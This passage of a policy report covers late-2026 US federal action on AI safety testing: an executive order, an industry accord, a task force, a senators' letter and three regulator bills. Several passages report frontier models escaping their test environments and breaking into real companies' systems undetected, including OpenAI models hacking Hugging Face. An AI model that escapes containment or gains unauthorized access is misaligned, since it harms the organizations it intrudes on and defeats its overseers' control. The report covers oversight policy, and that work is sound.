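The order was one of two documents that came out of a White House meeting and lunch with technology executives on 29 September. The other was an accord that the executives signed, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The Associated Press story on ABC News describes a voluntary safety pact in which Trump asked the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing". The pact followed reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

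By November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises, or whether the center would do the checking. The center would have been an obvious choice, since it already had testing agreements with five of the leading developers.

In mid-October, Johnson (2026) wrote in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that the administration had reached a safety-testing agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic and others but had not made it public. He may have meant the framework that the White House finished in August rather than the September accord.

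In September, Chris Painter, the president of the testing organization METR, described a weakness of self-policing to Congress. After OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI decides which outsiders may examine its unreleased models. Nondisclosure agreements limit what those outsiders can discuss afterward, although they may publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks. Painter also said that companies now rely largely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, because agents are too fast and too numerous for people to supervise.

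The center works under similar limits, but it does not depend on the companies for funding, and it can share what it learns with national security agencies. A pact that leaves the companies to judge their own compliance has neither advantage.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" within a week of the meeting, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the task force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, critical infrastructure operators and AI companies.

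The group has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of advanced AI and recommend how the government should respond, so it should finish around the beginning of February 2027. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* lists among the group's subjects how AI companies report breaches, as well as cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards, which are also the center's main subjects. TechRadar's columnist complained that Washington was pretending a change of terminology was a strategy. The criticism of the order is fair, but the task force at least has a defined assignment and a deadline.

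National security aides and the Commerce Department had been struggling over testing since May, and Clayton's selection put the head of the intelligence community, rather than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in charge of the White House's main study of the question. Johnson called Clayton the new "AI czar", David Sacks's old nickname. The intelligence agencies had not necessarily won, because the task force wrote recommendations and had no automatic control over testing.

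Trump also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks, the White House told the Associated Press. Sacks and Kratsios lead that council, and Sacks had reportedly opposed the first version of the June order. The council and the task force could therefore easily reach different conclusions about how much testing the government should do.

### Reporting to the White House

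The Associated Press reported on 8 November that, according to two former government officials, the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. Both former officials knew about the conversations about this, which were still going on, and spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions.

The headline said that staff "are reporting" to the White House, but the sources described only a request and continuing conversations, so the arrangement may have been only partly in place. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. It issued a statement about the Super Intelligence Force, the council's report and American leadership that neither confirmed nor denied what the former officials had said.

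The center's listed duties already included coordinating with the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios runs, so regular briefings on test results would be unremarkable. Requiring staff to take instructions from political aides or get their approval for findings would be a bigger change. The word "informally" doesn't make clear which arrangement is meant. An informal arrangement also has no written terms that Congress could examine.

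Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might politicize decisions affecting matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons. They also worried that the center's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, who works on emerging technology at the Federation of American Scientists, said the hope was to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" carry out policy for the public's benefit.

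The center had little formal independence to lose, as the June order to stop publishing had shown, although the story calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. It did have some practical distance from politics. Its staff worked inside a measurement agency, under a director who was an engineer, and companies found its opinions useful partly because people believed specialists had formed them.

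Nobody has reported that the White House changed a finding. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it did, because the center does not publish its assessments of American models. A company sees its own results but would have no reason to object if they were unduly favorable. An official who wanted to justify restrictions on a company might instead prefer a report that exaggerated the danger, and the administration had spent much of the year in conflict with Anthropic.

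Others argued that moving closer to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more funding. The argument about prominence is fairly strong. During the June dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5, the center reportedly had a high opinion of the model's safeguards, and direct access to the White House might have let it tell the decision-makers so before they acted.

The argument about money is weaker, because Congress decides how much the center receives. The White House can ask for more, but it had already requested a large increase in the center's small budget for 2027 before any reports of the new arrangement.

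Publishing summaries of its findings could have given the center much of the benefit with less of the risk. Officials would still have received the full results, and any large difference between the testers' findings and the White House's claims would have been easier to spot.

A full-time director would also have helped, because the director would normally take results to senior officials and could object if one of them wanted a conclusion changed. Arvind Raman had the rank to do this but was also running NIST, so White House requests could reach staff with less standing to refuse them. The center had also lost staff by then, according to the Associated Press, which didn't give a number.

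### The senators' letter

On 13 October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to Clayton and Kratsios, asking the White House to give the center more work. They were responding to incidents in which frontier models escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of real companies, organizations and governments. According to Johnson, the senators cited recent revelations that hundreds of such incidents, and possibly "tens of thousands", may have happened over several months without OpenAI's staff detecting them.

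The senators wanted the center to lead the writing of measurable standards for the safety and security of advanced AI. The standards would cover cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure, and the security of the places where companies develop and test their models, so that an agent could not escape or gain unauthorized access. The senators also wanted the center, the national laboratories and the Energy Department to become federal testing sites. Evaluators there would look for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities, and for signs that a model evades its restrictions or breaks rules on its own.

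The last part would move the center back toward the broader work it did before Lutnick limited it to "demonstrable risks" in 2025. After the summer's break-ins, models escaping their test environments also counted as a demonstrable risk, so the senators could ask for the broader work without reopening the argument about the center's name and purpose.

The two senators also asked for more expert staff at the center and NIST, and for a larger group of outside testers, including universities, independent research organizations and qualified companies. A larger group would reduce the dependence on evaluators chosen by the AI companies. But the center would need far more people and money to set standards, run a testing site and work with many outside evaluators, and the letter could not supply them. The letter's value was mostly political, because it showed that a Republican and the senior Democrat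 on the Senate Commerce Committee agreed on a larger role for the center.

The center belongs to the Commerce Department, but the senators wrote to the director of national intelligence and the president's science adviser. They evidently thought the White House would make the decisions about federal AI testing.

### Three bills for a regulator

Some members of Congress wanted to go much further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

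| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

All three would give a Commerce Department office the power the center has always lacked. The center would be the natural source of staff and methods for the new regulator because it has already tested unreleased models. Congress could build the regulator around the center or leave the center in NIST as a technical adviser. If lawmakers created a separate office with its own testers, the center might lose its best people to that office.

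Developers would also be less open with a regulator. They give the center versions of their models with weakened safeguards partly because it cannot use the results to stop a release. A law could compel them to hand over their models, but the voluntary help of their engineers, who know best how to get the full performance out of their own systems, would be hard to replace. This is an argument for keeping some of the center's research separate from enforcement.

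The bills would create quite different workloads. Under the MONITOR Act, a slow test would delay a product, so the evaluators would need enough staff to keep up with companies that now release models every few weeks. The SAFE AI Act would require staff who could work inside each company for long periods. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Someone would have to measure that growth, a task similar to the model comparisons the center already makes. The FRONTIER Act would put less pressure on the regulator to write rules, but without binding standards the regulator would find it harder to explain why one model was too dangerous to release and another was not.

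None of this was likely to affect the center soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills not passed by then lapse. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if a new Congress passed it in January, they would not begin until the middle of 2028. The administration had also just said it preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

### Fall's new job and the empty post

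On 13 October, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, announced that Chris Fall had joined its Economic Security and Technology Department as vice president. The Commerce Department had confirmed his resignation 85 days earlier and had not yet found a successor. According to CSIS, his new department includes the Wadhwani AI Center and has programs on international economics, energy, innovation and strategic technologies.

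The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the center still had no permanent head, and no appointment is known from the following four weeks. The center's page listed no director in late November. NIST's news list in early December had no item about one either, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits Fall's appointment.

By 5 December the search that the department had expected to finish within weeks had lasted almost 20:

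| Period | In charge | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2025 to 20 April 2026 | Apparently no director | 439 days |
| 20 to 23 April 2026 | Collin Burns | 4 days |
| 23 April to 20 July 2026 | Chris Fall | 88 days |
| 20 July to 5 December 2026 | Arvind Raman, acting | 138 days |

Raman had been temporary head for longer than Burns and Fall combined had been director. If the post stayed empty from Elizabeth Kelly's departure in February 2025 until Burns started, the center had a permanent director for only about a seventh of the time after Kelly left.

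The department may have been waiting for the Super Intelligence Force to finish its work. The force's recommendations could change what the center does or whom it answers to, and a serious candidate would want to know both before accepting. Waiting would leave the post empty until at least February 2027, while Congress and the White House decided what to do with the center.
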